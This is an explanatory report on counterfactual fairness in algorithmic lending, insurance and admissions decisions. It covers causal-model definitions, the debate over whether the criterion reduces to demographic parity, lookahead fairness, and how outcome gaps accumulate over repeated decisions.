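# Counterfactual fairness over long horizons

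## What does counterfactual fairness require?

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for judging predictions and decisions about people, especially those that software makes from past records. A prediction about someone meets the criterion if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced the idea in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), when lenders, insurers, employers and police forces were adopting such software, often training it on records that reflected earlier discrimination. The protected attribute, written $A$, is the characteristic on which a decision should not depend. Which characteristics deserve protection is a value judgement that people have to make before the mathematics starts.

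Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend to an applicant. It first predicts how much of the loan the applicant will repay ($\hat{Y}$), then decides to lend or refuse. The outcome ($Y$) is how much the applicant in fact repays, months or years later. The prediction and the decision are closely related, and Kusner and colleagues sometimes merge them (in their own loan example, $\hat{Y}$ is the decision to lend). This does little harm when a bank applies one fixed cutoff to everybody, because equal predictions then guarantee equal decisions. The outcome can't be merged with them in the same way, because it depends on what happens to the borrower after leaving the bank.

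### Computing what would have been

"Would have been the same" needs a method, and the usual one is a structural causal model: a set of equations, one for each observed variable, stating how that variable gets its value from its causes and from background factors $U$. Nobody observes the background factors, and nothing else in the model causes them. Here is an invented model for the bank, with two equations:

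$$X = 50 + U - 10A$$
$$Y = 40 + 0.8X$$

$X$ is a credit score, $Y$ is the percentage of the loan that a borrower repays, and $A$ is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group. $U$ stands for everything else that affects the score, such as thrift or luck, and averages zero in both groups. The term $-10A$ means that belonging to group 1 lowers a person's score by ten points, perhaps because local employers pass over its members.

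An intervention, written $do(A = a)$, sets the variable $A$ to the value $a$ from outside the model. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, describes it as minor surgery on the model that replaces the equation for $A$ with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. The average score in this population is 50 under $do(A = 0)$ and 40 under $do(A = 1)$.

A counterfactual concerns one person. Suppose an applicant from group 1 has a score of 55. Pearl's procedure calculates the score this same applicant would have had in group 0, in three steps. Abduction infers the background factors $U$ from the evidence. Since $55 = 50 + U - 10$, $U = 15$. Action replaces $A = 1$ with $A = 0$. Prediction runs the altered equations with the applicant's own $U$, which gives a score of $50 + 15 = 65$ and a repayment of $40 + 0.8 \times 65 = 92$ percent, compared with 84 percent in the actual world.

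The applicant keeps the value $U = 15$ in the counterfactual world, and nothing else in the model makes them the same person there. Their counterfactual score is therefore 65 rather than 50, the average for group 0. In more realistic models, the evidence does not determine $U$ exactly, so abduction gives a probability distribution over $U$ and prediction gives a distribution over scores.

### The definition

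Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every person with features $X = x$ and attribute $A = a$,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every possible prediction $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute can take. Here $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ is the prediction this person would have received had $A$ been $a'$, with the person's own $U$ carried over. Both sides condition on the same facts, namely who this person actually is. The left side gives the distribution of predictions for the person as things stand. The right side gives it after someone has switched $A$ and recomputed everything downstream of $A$.

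If the bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 60, it refuses the applicant above, who has 55, but would have lent to the same applicant in group 0, who would have had 65, so the rule is not counterfactually fair. A rule that lends whenever $U$ is at least 10 is counterfactually fair, because it gives the applicant the loan in both worlds and everyone else also gets the same decision in both.

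Popular restatements often leave out the step of recomputing the attributes that $A$ affects. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a loan decision that stays the same under another race or gender so long as "all other attributes remain constant", and Google's *Fairness* course material uses two candidates who are identical apart from their group. On that reading, the applicant's score stays at 55 in the counterfactual world, so the cutoff of 60 counts as counterfactually fair. Any other rule that ignores $A$ also counts as fair, however much its inputs depend on $A$. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) keeps the original definition, in which switching the attribute also changes whatever it causes.

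Counterfactual fairness compares predictions for each individual, even though averages are much easier to estimate. A test based on averages would require only equal approval rates under $do(A = 0)$ and $do(A = 1)$. Kusner and colleagues object that a bank could pass such a test while discriminating strongly against half of the individuals and strongly in favour of the other half. The individual comparison rules that out, but it does not require accurate predictions, so a bank that tossed a coin for each applicant would satisfy it.

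### Why leaving the attribute out does not work

A simple way to satisfy the definition is to predict using only variables that are not downstream of $A$. These variables keep their values when $A$ changes, so the predictor gives the same answer in both worlds. The background factors $U$ qualify by construction, so any function of $U$ is counterfactually fair. A predictor may also use variables that $A$ affects, but only if the effects cancel, which seldom happens by accident.

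Deleting $A$ from the data is a much weaker requirement than counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues show this with an insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, and they also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anybody else and have no more accidents. If the insurer ignores race but charges more for red cars, it will overcharge that group.

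In equations, let $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ be the preference for red cars and $Y = \gamma U$ the accident rate, where $U$ is aggressiveness and is independent of $A$. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X$ alone gives the prediction $\lambda X$ with

$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\gamma v_U}{\alpha^2 v_A + \beta^2 v_U}$$

where $v_A$ and $v_U$ are the variances of $A$ and $U$. Set all three coefficients to 1 and the variances equal, and $\lambda$ is one half. Switching a driver from $A = 0$ to $A = 1$ now raises $X$ by 1 and the predicted accident rate by one half, while the true rate stays where it was. If the insurer regresses on both $X$ and $A$, the fitted prediction is $X - A$, which equals $U$. The regression uses race to subtract the part of the colour preference that race produced. The insurer has to look at race in order to be fair about it.

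This approach works only because race does not affect accidents in this example. In the bank example, group membership lowers the score, and the score determines repayment. A regression on both $X$ and $A$ would therefore reproduce $Y$, including the eight points by which group membership lowers repayment. Even a perfect forecast of repayment would be counterfactually unfair. Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence: they would not let a lender base its decision on a real default if the person was qualified for a job, was turned away by a prejudiced employer, and defaulted for lack of a wage.

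### Building a fair predictor

Since $U$ is invisible, someone has to reconstruct it, and the reconstruction needs assumptions. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels.

- Level 1 uses only observed variables that do not lie downstream of $A$. It needs no equations, just a view on what causes what, but where $A$ is race or sex there may be hardly any such variables.
- Level 2 posits a hidden variable, on the strength of knowledge about the field, and treats it as a cause of the observed ones with some randomness left over. The predictor uses an estimate of the hidden variable.
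- Level 3 posits fully deterministic equations, for instance that each observed variable is a function of its causes plus an error term. The error terms can then be computed for each person and go into the predictor.

Their illustration uses a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict first-year grades from college grades, entrance exam (LSAT) score, race and sex. The researchers could not use Level 1 because they believed that race and sex influence every available measure. For Level 2, they assumed that a hidden variable, "knowledge", affects college grades, exam score and first-year grades, and they predicted first-year grades from their estimate of knowledge alone. For Level 3, they regressed college grades and exam score on race and sex and used the residuals, the part of each that race and sex did not account for, to make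 the prediction.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | everything, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | college grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | residuals | 0.918 |

The researchers measured root mean squared error on students held out from the fitting. Compared with the full model, the error was about 6 percent higher for the fair model at Level 2 and 5 percent higher at Level 3. To test the two ordinary models for fairness, the researchers simulated students from the Level 2 equations, switched their race or sex, and checked whether the predictions changed. Switching race changed the predictions, but switching sex barely did, because sex had little influence on grades or exam scores in the fitted model.

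As Kusner and colleagues acknowledge, that check assumes the Level 2 model is true. It therefore measures how much accuracy a predictor loses by being fair under the stated assumptions. It is not evidence that a predictor built on "knowledge" would have been fair to actual applicants.

Data alone cannot settle which causal model to use. Infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even the data from a perfect experiment, and they can imply different answers about what would have happened to a given person. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) discusses a university that predicts whether students will graduate on time. Race might affect hours of study only because some students need a job, or it might also have a direct effect, and each assumption leads to a different fair predictor. Requiring fairness under every conceivable model would, in the limit,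 allow only predictors that give everyone the same number. The paper instead proposes a weaker requirement: the predictions in the actual and counterfactual worlds must differ by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, under each of several plausible models. Researchers also disagree about whether race can count as a cause at all, and whether some routes of influence from $A$ are acceptable, as path-specific versions of the criterion allow.

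### Group criteria, and whether this is just one of them

Most other fairness criteria compare groups and need no causal model. Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. Equalised odds, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), requires equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and likewise among those who would not. Calibration requires that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate regardless of group. The last two can conflict, and the standard example is COMPAS, a score that American judges use to gauge whether a defendant will reoffend. Russell and colleagues recount that black and white defendants with equal scores reoffended at similar rates, yet the score wrongly marked black defendants as future offenders more often than white defendants. Outside special cases, no score can satisfy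 both equalised odds and calibration.

Kusner and colleagues think this conflict matters less than it seems. Equalised odds and calibration both measure a prediction against $Y$, and if $A$ causes $Y$, then $Y$ already reflects the disadvantage. The fair rule in the bank example does violate calibration. Among applicants with $U = 15$, 92 percent of group 0 repay, compared with 84 percent of group 1.

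Demographic parity does not refer to $Y$, and it is more closely related to counterfactual fairness. Its weakness is that it constrains only group totals. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits equal proportions of men and women but picks only the women who faced the fewest barriers. Parity holds, but the women who faced more barriers are no better off. Counterfactual fairness is supposed to improve on parity because it applies to individuals. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that it does not.

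They offered a proof in each direction. The first averages the definition of counterfactual fairness over all the people in a group. If $U$ is independent of $A$, as they assume, a counterfactually fair predictor must have the same distribution of predictions in every group, which is demographic parity. The converse starts with any predictor that satisfies parity, treats its output as the hidden variable $u$, and defines a new predictor that outputs $u$. Parity guarantees that $u$ is independent of $A$, and switching $A$ while holding $u$ fixed doesn't change the prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

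Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that the converse is wrong. Silva co-wrote the 2017 paper and so has a stake in the matter, but the counterexample is short enough to check by hand. Let scores follow a bell curve in each group, and let the bank predict from how many standard deviations an applicant stands above or below the average of the applicant's own group. The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, and parity holds. Now take someone in group 0 who stands two standard deviations above average. Where would this person have stood in group 1? That depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the score a person gets in one world and the score the same person gets in the other. If $\rho = 1$, the person would still have been two standard deviations up, and the prediction is fair. If $\rho = 0.5$, the expected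 standing is only one standard deviation up, give or take 0.87, and the prediction is not fair. No data can reveal $\rho$, because nobody lives in both worlds. (The two-equation model of the bank has $\rho = 1$ built in, since a single $U$ enters the score whatever the group.)

Counterfactual fairness does imply parity in simple settings. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) also derives this result where there is no hidden common cause. But Silva points out that a counterfactually fair predictor may use variables that come before $A$ and are merely correlated with it. Suppose the bank considered the region where an applicant's family lived, and this region differed between the groups without being an effect of $A$. Every individual comparison could then come out equal even though the groups' approval rates differed.

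Rosenblatt and Witter knew about the difficulty. They cite an earlier result that parity does not deliver counterfactual fairness once both the predictor and the causal model are given, and they say that their theorem concerns someone who may choose the causal model freely. The disagreement is about whether that freedom is legitimate, and it is hard to see how it could be. A causal model is a claim about how people got their scores, and a bank cannot make its lending fair by renaming its own output. Silva has the stronger argument, although a year later papers such as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treated the equivalence as an established result.

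Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments are more useful than their theorem. They reran the law-school illustration and got errors of 0.881 for the full model, 0.936 for Level 2 and 0.908 for Level 3. Two simple methods for achieving parity had errors of 0.919 and 0.921, better than Level 2. They also tested whether the Level 3 residuals were independent of race and sex, as the model requires. The entrance-exam residuals clearly were not, with a p-value around $10^{-18}$, so Level 3, the more accurate of the two fair predictors, relies on an assumption that the data contradict.

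In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) have since found a version of the equivalence that does hold. If the hidden variable (ability, say) is independent of $A$ and can be worked out from what is observed, and the remaining randomness is drawn afresh in each world, then counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity within each level of ability. Parity over the whole population is a weaker requirement, and how much weaker depends on the causal model. On the law-school data, with ability estimated as in Level 2, enforcing overall parity removed about 91 percent of the counterfactual unfairness. With ability estimated by a neural network instead, enforcing overall parity made the measured unfairness more than sixteen times worse.

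### The outcome is not in the formula

The definition contains $\hat{Y}$ but not $Y$. Kusner and colleagues use $Y$ to train a predictor, but whether the predictor is fair depends only on how $\hat{Y}$ responds to a change in $A$. The criterion therefore requires decision fairness (equal treatment by the decision-maker) rather than outcome fairness (equal results for the person afterwards).

A reviewer of the 2017 paper raised this point, and Kusner and colleagues answered it in an appendix. Even if banks allocate business loans fairly between men and women, customers might still avoid businesses owned by women. Kusner and colleagues wrote that their method covers only what a decision-maker can influence, though they hoped fair lending would eventually weaken the prejudice. Silva makes the same concession about university admissions. A fair prediction can get a disadvantaged candidate a place,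 but the candidate then faces the same kind of obstacles at university that lowered their earlier grades.

Under the bank's fair rule, the applicant with $U = 15$ gets the loan in both worlds, but repays 84 percent in the actual world and 92 percent in the other. This eight-point difference is a counterfactual gap, which is the difference between a person's outcome in the actual world and in the world where $A$ differs. Now suppose that customers also shun members of group 1, which lowers their repayment by another 20 points. The gap widens to 28 points, but the rule is still counterfactually fair.

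## Why can equal decisions lead to unequal outcomes?

A decision is only one cause of what happens to a person afterwards. A borrower who gets a loan still has to find customers, and a released defendant still needs somewhere to live. If circumstances like these depend on $A$, the same decision can have different effects in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, give an example that fits in one equation. A public agency can pay for someone to move to a neighbourhood with good transport links. Let $Z$ be 1 if a person gets this subsidy, and let $Y$ be their total income over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars:

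$$Y = X + 100Z + 50Z \cdot \mathbb{I}(A = w) + U$$

$X$ measures professional qualifications, and $\mathbb{I}(A = w)$ equals 1 for members of the majority group $w$ and 0 for everyone else. The subsidy is worth 100 to a minority recipient and 150 to a majority recipient. Without it, two people from different groups with the same $X$ and $U$ earn the same, because $A$ appears only in the term with $Z$. If the agency treats them equally by paying for both to move, it creates an earnings gap of 50.

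*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of fairness counterfactually. Decision fairness (called "action fairness" in the paper) holds if a person's chance of getting each decision is the same in both worlds, and outcome fairness holds if the person's expected result is the same in both. One of the paper's examples is a job-training programme that admits people evenly, but some cannot finish it because they lack transport, have relatives to care for or run out of money. The managers control admissions directly but can affect job placements only through whom they admit.

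Bian and colleagues estimated the outcome gap that remains under fair decisions, using 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records with sex as the protected attribute. The decision was whether to class a driver as high risk, and the outcome was the customer's benefit, which falls as the premium rises. They measured each gap as the average squared difference between the two worlds. A rule designed for decision fairness had a decision gap of 0.00 and an outcome gap of 0.49, compared with 0.38 and 1.10 for a rule designed only for revenue. Fair decisions therefore removed more than half of the outcome gap. However, the records contained no premiums, so the researchers generated them and adjusted them by sex, and some of the remaining gap comes from that adjustment.

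The other dataset covers 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, and the outcome was whether they later worked in a startup. The decision-fair rule left an outcome gap of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the unconstrained rule. The gap is measured as a squared probability, so 0.03 corresponds to a typical difference of about 17 percentage points.

### Two different failures

People who warn that fairness may not last may mean either that a decision rule stops meeting its fairness criterion or that it keeps meeting the criterion while people's outcomes diverge.

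Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, show that a predictor can satisfy a fairness criterion based on observed outcomes, such as calibration, in training but violate it once people act on the predictions. In an invented example, an employment office flags some jobseekers as high risk. Without help, 60 percent of the flagged men and 60 percent of the flagged women would stay out of work for a year. The office sends everyone it flags on a course that better suits the jobs men apply for, and afterwards 40 percent of the flagged men and 50 percent of the flagged women stay out of work. The flag no longer indicates the same risk for both sexes, because the office acted on it. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend "counterfactual" criteria instead, by which they mean criteria based on what would have happened under a different decision, not in a different group.

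Counterfactual fairness does not refer to the outcome, so it avoids this problem. Zezulka and Genin (2024) point out in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* that causal criteria can still hold after deployment as long as the causal structure leading to the prediction stays the same. But that structure may change. Suppose the bank works out $U$ by adding ten points back to the scores of group 1, and then local employers become more prejudiced, so that membership lowers scores by 15 points. An applicant from group 1 with $U = 12$ now scores 47. The bank infers that $U = 7$ and refuses the loan, though it would have lent to the same applicant in group 0. The bank's rule is no longer counterfactually fair, but the bank can repair it by estimating the equations again.

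Re-estimation does not help when outcomes diverge under a rule that is still fair, as they did once customers shunned borrowers from group 1. Zezulka and Genin object that causal criteria are "not probative" of whether an algorithm worsens inequality, because the inequality arises from what happens after the prediction.

Their own study shows how equal treatment can preserve a gap. They used Swiss records from 2003 to simulate an employment service that uses risk scores to decide who gets training first. In those records, 43.6 percent of unemployed women and 39.7 percent of unemployed men became long-term unemployed. When the scores were constrained to satisfy demographic parity or equality of opportunity, men and women got roughly equal numbers of places on the effective programmes and benefited to a similar extent, so the gap barely changed. Without those constraints, women received higher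 risk scores and got more of the places, which narrowed the gap.

Zezulka and Genin did not test counterfactual fairness. But a counterfactually fair score also satisfies demographic parity in simple settings, so using one would probably have distributed the places in much the same way.

### Lookahead counterfactual fairness

Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness*, begin with a loan applicant who can repay in the actual world but could not in the counterfactual one. A counterfactually fair lender gives this applicant the same chance of a loan in both worlds. If the applicant gets the loan in both, they repay it in the actual world but default in the counterfactual one, where their credit score gets worse. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, trace such cases to an assumption in many fairness criteria that "fair predictions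 have fair outcomes".

Zuo and colleagues therefore move the requirement from the prediction to what comes after it. Let $Y$ be a person's present status, such as their ability to repay, and let $Y^{*}$ be their status once they have responded to the prediction. A predictor satisfies lookahead counterfactual fairness if

$$P(Y^{*}_{a} = y \mid x, a) = P(Y^{*}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every person, every $y$ and every other value $a'$ of the attribute. This is the original definition with $Y^{*}$ in place of $\hat{Y}$. It is a little stricter than outcome fairness as Bian and colleagues define it, since it compares whole distributions and they compare averages.

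To apply the definition, one has to specify how people respond. Zuo and colleagues assume that people work on whatever raises their prediction, and work hardest on whatever raises it most. In their worked example, $A$ is either 1 or $-1$, and there are two background factors:

$$X = U_1, \qquad Y = U_2 + X + A$$

The predictor is $\hat{Y} = U_1 + U_2$. It uses only background factors, so it is counterfactually fair. People then increase each factor by the slope of the prediction with respect to that factor. Both slopes are 1, so

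$$U_1^{*} = U_1 + 1, \qquad U_2^{*} = U_2 + 1, \qquad Y^{*} = U_1 + U_2 + 2 + A$$

Take someone with $U_1 = 0.3$ and $U_2 = 0.2$:

| | If $A = 1$ | If $A = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Status before responding | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Status after responding | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The person gains 2 in each world, so the gap of 2 between the worlds remains. If the predictor ran again, it would give 2.5 in both worlds, so it would still be counterfactually fair.

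Strictly, the definition conditions on $X$ and $A$, which reveal $U_1$ but not $U_2$. If $U_2$ can lie anywhere between $-1$ and 1, as in the example, a person with $X = 0.3$ ends up somewhere between 2.3 and 4.3 in one world and between 0.3 and 2.3 in the other. (The formulas that Zuo and colleagues print for these distributions leave out $U_2$, but this slip does not affect their conclusion.)

Zuo and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models. With 1,000 simulated people and ten features, the average gap was 1.296 before people responded and stayed at 1.296 afterward, under both a counterfactually fair predictor and an ordinary one. On the law-school data, with sex as the protected attribute, the gap in first-year grades after the response was 0.026 under both. The law-school responses were simulated too, since no one observed students reacting to a prediction, so these experiments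 show what happens if people respond as the model assumes. Zuo and colleagues also trained predictors that do meet the lookahead criterion.

### Must a fair predictor leave a gap?

Zuo and colleagues present the example as one case of a general theorem. According to the theorem, every counterfactually fair predictor violates lookahead counterfactual fairness if a person's response depends only on their background factors and the prediction, so that $U^{*} = r(U, \hat{Y})$, and if $Y$ already has different distributions in the two worlds.

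The proof, in an appendix, expresses $Y$ as a function $f(U, A)$. Because the prediction is the same in both worlds, the response is too, and the person arrives at the same $U^{*}$ in each. Their later status is then $f(U^{*}, a)$ in one world and $f(U^{*}, a')$ in the other. The proof's conclusion that these two must differ in distribution does not follow from the difference between $f(U, a)$ and $f(U, a')$, because the response may take people to a value of $U$ at which $A$ makes no difference.

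Let $Y = AU$, where $A$ is 1 or 2. For example, $U$ could be the amount a person has borrowed and $Y$ the amount they owe, with lenders charging one group double. Someone with $U = 3$ owes 3 in one world and 6 in the other. If the person responds by paying off the loan, $U$ becomes zero and they owe nothing in either world. The gap disappears even though all the conditions of the theorem hold. The response rule from the worked example can produce this result. The predictor $\hat{Y} = -U^2/2$ is counterfactually fair because it depends on $U$ alone. Its slope is $-U$, so the person moves to $U - U = 0$.

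The theorem holds if $A$ enters additively, that is, if $Y = g(U) + h(A)$ with $h(a)$ different from $h(a')$. The response then changes $g(U)$ by the same amount in both worlds and does not change the difference between $h(a)$ and $h(a')$. The worked example and the two-equation model of the bank both have this form.

The proof also assumes that the predictor gives the same prediction in both worlds for each value of $U$, but counterfactual fairness only requires the predictions to have the same distribution. Suppose $U$ is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability and cannot be inferred from $X$. Let $A$ also be 1 or $-1$, let $Y = U + A$, and let the prediction be $AU$. In either world the prediction is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, so it is counterfactually fair, although each value of $U$ gets opposite predictions in the two worlds. If people respond by moving to $U - U\hat{Y}$, which equals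 $U - A$, then $Y^{*} = U$ in both worlds. This predictor is unrealistic, and any predictor computed from $U$ alone avoids the problem, but the theorem needs both extra conditions because it is stated for every counterfactually fair predictor.

When $A$ multiplies $U$, a fair prediction can also widen the gap. Suppose again that $Y = AU$, but that $Y$ is now income and the prediction is $U$ itself. The prediction has slope 1 in $U$, so someone with $U = 3$ moves to 4. Their income rises from 3 to 4 in the world where $A = 1$ and from 6 to 8 in the world where $A = 2$. The person makes the same effort in both worlds but gains twice as much income in the second, so the gap grows from 3 to 4.

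Zuo and colleagues ran a simulation of this multiplicative kind, but they present its results misleadingly. They report an average gap after the response of 11.2 under the counterfactually fair predictor and 17.5 under the ordinary one, and call this a 35.9 percent improvement. By their own definition, the percentage should compare the gaps before and after the response, but it matches the difference between the two predictors. If the background factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in their main simulation, the coefficients they print imply a starting gap of only about 2.2, so the gap grew about fivefold under the fair predictor. The 14 percent improvement they report for another non-linear model also matches the difference between the two predictors (0.93 against 1.08).

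### When fair decisions are enough

If $A$ affects the outcome only through the decision, making the same decision in both worlds closes the gap completely. For example, a pension office that used to pay one group less can close the gap in payments by setting the same payment in both worlds. *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about a school. If the school could set its graduates' salaries, reducing discrimination in salaries would be no different from reducing it in predictions.

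Equal repayment at the same credit score is not enough to meet this condition. In the original model of the bank, two borrowers with the same score repay the same share of the loan whichever group they belong to, but group membership changes the score itself, and an eight-point gap remains.

Equal decisions can also lead to equal average outcomes if the groups' advantages offset each other. Imagine men and women with the same qualifications. With training, the women earn 1 unit more than the men, and without it they earn 3 units less. If a lottery gives training to 75 percent of each sex, average earnings are equal, since $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. Bian and colleagues prove that if one group does better whichever decision is made, no rule can equalise both the decisions and the expected outcomes.

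### Who answers for later outcomes?

The bank could reply that it did not make its borrowers' customers prejudiced. Kusner, Russell and colleagues account for this limit by defining an impact as an event that depends both on decisions someone controls and on factors they do not. They note that a university decides whom to admit but not what a graduate earns five years later. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues instead that predictions should describe the world accurately, including its prejudice, and that the rule for distributing resources should correct for that prejudice. On this view, whoever writes the rule is responsible for unequal outcomes. An employment service, for example, would allocate help so that men and women end up with equal chances of finding work.

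The bank's defence is much weaker when the decision-maker can choose how large the gap will be. Kusner, Russell and colleagues return to the housing subsidy, where two equally qualified neighbours of different races want to move but there is money for only one. When one leaves, property prices fall and the other suffers. If the majority neighbour moves, five years later that neighbour earns \$100,000 a year and the minority neighbour earns \$10,000. If the minority neighbour moves, the majority neighbour earns \$60,000 and the minority neighbour \$50,000. Their combined income is \$110,000 either way, but the agency decides whether the gap is \$90,000 or \$10,000, even though it did not create the prejudice.

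Under the American doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can count as discrimination if it harms a protected group, even unintentionally. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) therefore associates this doctrine with outcome fairness, and associates disparate treatment with the direct effects of $A$. But the "outcome" in a disparate impact case is usually who got the job or the loan, which this report calls a decision. The doctrine seldom covers what happens to the person years later.

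It seems reasonable to hold decision-makers responsible for the difference they could foreseeably have made, compared with their other options, not for the whole gap. Zezulka and Genin similarly treat forecasting the effect on outcomes as part of due diligence. How much this demands depends on the institution. An employment service exists to get people into work, so it can hardly deny responsibility for re-employment. It might even take on what *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) calls "impact remediation", intervening specifically to reduce an existing disparity.

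The applicant with $U = 15$ would repay 92 percent of a bank loan if they were in group 0, but only 64 percent in the actual world, where they are in group 1, once customers shun that group. The loan may therefore leave the applicant worse off than a refusal would. If the bank refuses because it foresees this, it treats the applicant differently because of their group. If it lends, it does so expecting a default that the same person in group 0 would probably have avoided.

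## How does a gap grow when decisions are repeated?

Most people deal with lenders, employers and public agencies more than once, and each decision changes the record that the next decision-maker sees. A borrower who defaults this year applies next year with a lower score. A gap between the actual and counterfactual worlds may fade, level off or keep growing, depending on how one round affects the next.

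### A one-equation model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Let $S_t$ be a person's financial standing in round $t$ and $D_t$ the amount of credit they receive in that round. Then

$$S_{t+1} = rS_t + bD_t + cA + U_t$$

Here $r$ is the share of a person's standing that carries over to the next round, and $b$ is how much each unit of credit adds. $U_t$ is luck, such as an illness or a windfall, and is the same in both worlds. $A = 1$ marks the advantaged group (the reverse of the bank example), so $c$ is what belonging to that group adds in every round, perhaps through friendlier customers or cheaper housing.

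The counterfactual gap $G_t$ is the person's standing with $A = 1$ minus their standing with $A = 0$. Subtracting one world's equation from the other's cancels the luck:

$$G_{t+1} = rG_t + b\,(D_t^{1} - D_t^{0}) + c$$

where $D_t^{1}$ and $D_t^{0}$ are the credit the person gets in each world. If decisions are counterfactually fair, the two are equal and the middle term vanishes:

$$G_{t+1} = rG_t + c$$

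(If the decisions involve chance, they are equal only on average, and $G_t$ is then the average gap.) Now suppose the lender instead gives credit in proportion to standing, so that $D_t = kS_t$. The difference in credit is $kG_t$, and

$$G_{t+1} = (r + bk)\,G_t + c$$

Set $r = 0.9$, $c = 1$ and $bk = 0.08$, and let the person start with the same standing in both worlds.

| Gap after | Fair decisions | Decisions that track standing |
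|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 rounds | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 rounds | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 50 rounds | 9.9 | 31.8 |
| Ceiling | 10 | 50 |

Under fair decisions, the gap loses a tenth of its size each round and gains 1, so it stops growing at 10, where the loss equals the gain. When decisions track standing, the gap still gains 1 each round but loses only a fiftieth of its size, so it stops growing at 50.

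Counterfactual fairness therefore removes the decision's own feedback, $bk$, but leaves $c$ and $r$ unchanged. This helps more over longer horizons. After ten rounds, the gap under fair decisions is 29 percent smaller than under decisions that track standing, and in the long run it is 80 percent smaller.

The two columns agree in the first round because the person starts with the same standing in both worlds, so even a lender who tracks standing gives them the same credit. That lender's rule is counterfactually fair at launch but unfair from the second decision onward, even though the rule hasn't changed. *FairSense* (2025) describes a similar drift for a lender that satisfies demographic parity at launch but stops satisfying it as credit scores shift.

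To stay fair, the lender has to subtract whatever group membership has added so far. In this example, that is 1 point at the second decision, 1.9 at the third and 2.7 at the fourth. The bank that added ten points back to group 1's scores made one fixed correction, but when decisions are repeated, the correction has to grow with the gap.

### Accumulating and compounding

In both columns the gap accumulates because each round adds a new disadvantage of 1 and only part of the old gap wears off. If $c$ fell to zero, the gap would fade by itself. For example, if customers and landlords stopped treating people unequally when the gap was 10, ten rounds later it would be 3.5 under fair decisions and 8.2 under decisions that track standing. Decisions that track standing therefore slow the recovery but don't prevent it.

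A gap compounds only if the factor multiplying $G_t$ is greater than 1. The gap then grows even when $c$ is zero. With $bk = 0.15$ the factor is 1.05, and a gap of 10 grows to 16.3 in ten rounds, by a larger amount each time. Fair decisions would stop this growth by removing $bk$, unless $r$ itself were above 1, as it can be for wealth that earns interest faster than its owner spends it.

People often call any widening gap "compounding", but it can be hard to tell from a short series whether a gap is compounding. Starting from no gap and with $c = 1$, the gap after ten rounds is 9.1 with a factor of 0.98 and 10.9 with a factor of 1.02. The first gap will never exceed 50, while the second will grow without limit.

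In *Precarity*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and colleagues (2021) simulated 10,000 households over ten monthly rounds, with incomes and expenses based on American statistics. A single income cutoff determined who got a favourable decision, and decisions moved income up or down in steps of 10 percent. The researchers scored each household's precarity from its starting position, its net decline and how erratic its path was. Precarity rose clearly among the poorest 29 percent of households, rose less in the middle, and stayed low or fell among the richest 19 percent.

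The decision in the simulation tracks standing, because a household that falls below the cutoff is likely to be below it again next month. The simulation has no demographic groups, so it contains nothing like $c$. Nokhiz and colleagues also tried paying \$1,500 a month to households below the cutoff. The payments reduced precarity if they began in the first round but had a negligible effect if they began in the sixth. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the households were already past recovery. Their measure may exaggerate this, since it covers a household's whole history and late help can change only the last few rounds.

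### When the same loan helps one borrower and hurts another

So far, we have assumed that a unit of credit is worth the same amount, $b$, to everybody. People who are already worse off often benefit less from loans, because they are more likely to default. Suppose that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting takes off 150. A borrower with an 80 percent chance of repaying gains $0.8 \times 75 - 0.2 \times 150 = 30$ points on average. A borrower with a 50 percent chance loses 37.5 points on average.

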